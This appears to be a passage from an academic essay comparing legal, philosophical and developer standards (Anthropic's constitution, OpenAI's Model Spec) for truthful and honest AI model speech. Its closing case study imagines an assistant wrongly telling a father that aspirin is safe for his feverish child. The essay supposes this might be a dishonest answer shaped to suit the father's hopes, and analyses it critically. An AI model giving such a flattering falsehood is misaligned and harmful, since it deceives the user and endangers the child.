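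The definition of careless speech seems too broad to serve as a legal rule. If a user asks for the capital of France and the assistant replies "Paris" without a reference, the answer meets the definition. Guidebooks rarely give references either, and we don't usually call them careless, but their readers have less need to see sources because an author and a publisher answer for the book. References partly substitute for an author, and they matter most for claims that readers can't easily check.

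The appeal to democratic processes also needs limits. The public can reasonably have a say in which historical viewpoints a model should represent, or how cautious it should be, but it can't decide by vote whether a medicine is safe.

### What developers demand of their models

Developers' published rules lean towards honesty. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values and behaviour that Anthropic wants its Claude models to have. Anthropic wants Claude to be "truthful", but defines this as sincerely asserting only what Claude believes to be true, which Evans and colleagues would call honesty.

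The rules are stricter than the ones most people follow. Claude should not tell even a white lie, such as claiming to love a gift one dislikes. It should not create false impressions through technically true statements or selective emphasis, which would rule out the remark about the new tent. It should express neither more nor less confidence than it has, which is close to what DeVilling asks for. Anthropic's reason is partly that Claude talks to so many people, so a lie that seems harmless in one conversation could damage people's trust in all the others.

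Anthropic also says Claude should base its confidence on evidence and sound reasoning, even where this conflicts with official scientific or government bodies. Evans and colleagues wanted institutions to judge whether an AI system was truthful, whereas Anthropic's rule often leaves the model to judge for itself what the evidence supports. This protects users from official bodies' mistakes, but less from the model's own.

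Claude's honesty rules apply to what it sincerely asserts in its own voice. When a user asks for a persuasive essay or a role-play, both the user and Claude know that the result doesn't directly express Claude's views. Anthropic calls such statements "performative assertions". Claude can also explain what a tarot card means without endorsing tarot, because the context makes clear that it is answering within the practice of tarot. A business can have Claude use another name, such as "Aria from TechCorp", but Claude must not claim to be human when someone sincerely asks whether it is.

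Ruyant thus treats a chat as pretence until a person adopts the text, whereas Anthropic assumes that Claude is speaking for itself unless the context shows otherwise. Anthropic's assumption fits better with how people use assistants, but it depends on there being a speaker with beliefs to express. If Claude has no beliefs, it can't break the rule against asserting what it doesn't believe. The rule might still be useful in training, for example by making Claude's answers more consistent across conversations. The published rules govern Claude's conduct, and in publishing them Anthropic didn't promise users that it would answer for a particular output.

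OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes as its formal framework for model behaviour. OpenAI explains one of the Spec's principles, "Seek the truth together", by comparing the model to "a high-integrity human assistant". Integrity is a quality of character, so this principle too treats the model as a kind of speaker, though seeking the truth also requires caring about getting the facts right. OpenAI's rules take priority over instructions from businesses that build on its models, and those businesses' instructions take priority over users'. Within the limits OpenAI sets, businesses and users can override many of the guidelines, so they partly determine how the assistant speaks.

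### A wrong answer about aspirin

Suppose a father asks an assistant whether he can give aspirin to his ten-year-old daughter, who has the flu. The assistant replies, "Yes, aspirin is a safe way to bring her fever down." This is false. Doctors advise against it because aspirin is linked to Reye's syndrome, a rare but dangerous illness in children. The warning is common in medical sources, so it was presumably also common in the training text. The table compares this answer with a correct one, a plain "No" with no explanation:

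| Position | "Yes, aspirin is safe" | "No" |
|---|---|---|
| Chatting is make-believe | A line in an imagined conversation | The same |
| Bullshit is indifference to truth | Bullshit | Bullshit |
| Bullshit is output that doesn't help | Bullshit | Not bullshit |
| Confidence should match evidence | Overconfident | Acceptable |
| No negligent falsehoods | Negligent | Acceptable |
| No careless speech | Careless | Careless, as it gives no source |
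| Honesty | Depends on what the assistant believes | Depends on what the assistant believes |

The false answer fails under most of these positions, but they differ more on the correct one. Hicks, Humphries and Slater would object to both answers because of how the system produced them. Wachter and colleagues would want the father to receive a source as well as the answer. The "No" passes both Wyatt's test and a truthfulness standard, because it is true and keeps the girl safe.

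To judge whether the "Yes" was honest, we would have to ask the assistant the same question in other conversations. If it consistently warned against aspirin there, it may have said yes because the father mentioned he had nothing else in the house and hoped aspirin would be fine. In that case, assuming it has beliefs, it broke Anthropic's rule. If it recommended aspirin every time, the answer was probably an honest mistake, though just as dangerous to the girl.

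The verdicts on the false answer also differ from one another if we change what the assistant could have known. If researchers had discovered the danger only last week, after the network's training ended, and the assistant couldn't search the web, the answer would no longer be negligent, and its confidence would match the evidence the system had. Any doctor would have said the same a month ago. The answer would still count as careless speech because it contains a factual error, and it would still be bullshit by Wyatt's definition, which seems unfair.

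The father may care more about whom he can complain to than about what to call the answer. Under the legal duty that Wachter and colleagues propose, the provider would have to reduce such errors, and a regulator could act even if the father never complained. Under a truthfulness standard, an evaluator could record the failure against the model. Anthropic's honesty rules provide a way to judge whether the assistant misbehaved, but they don't entitle the father to anything. Ruyant would say he had misused a text predictor, with the company's encouragement. But if a clinic had copied the answer into a leaflet, even Ruyant would hold the clinic responsible for it.
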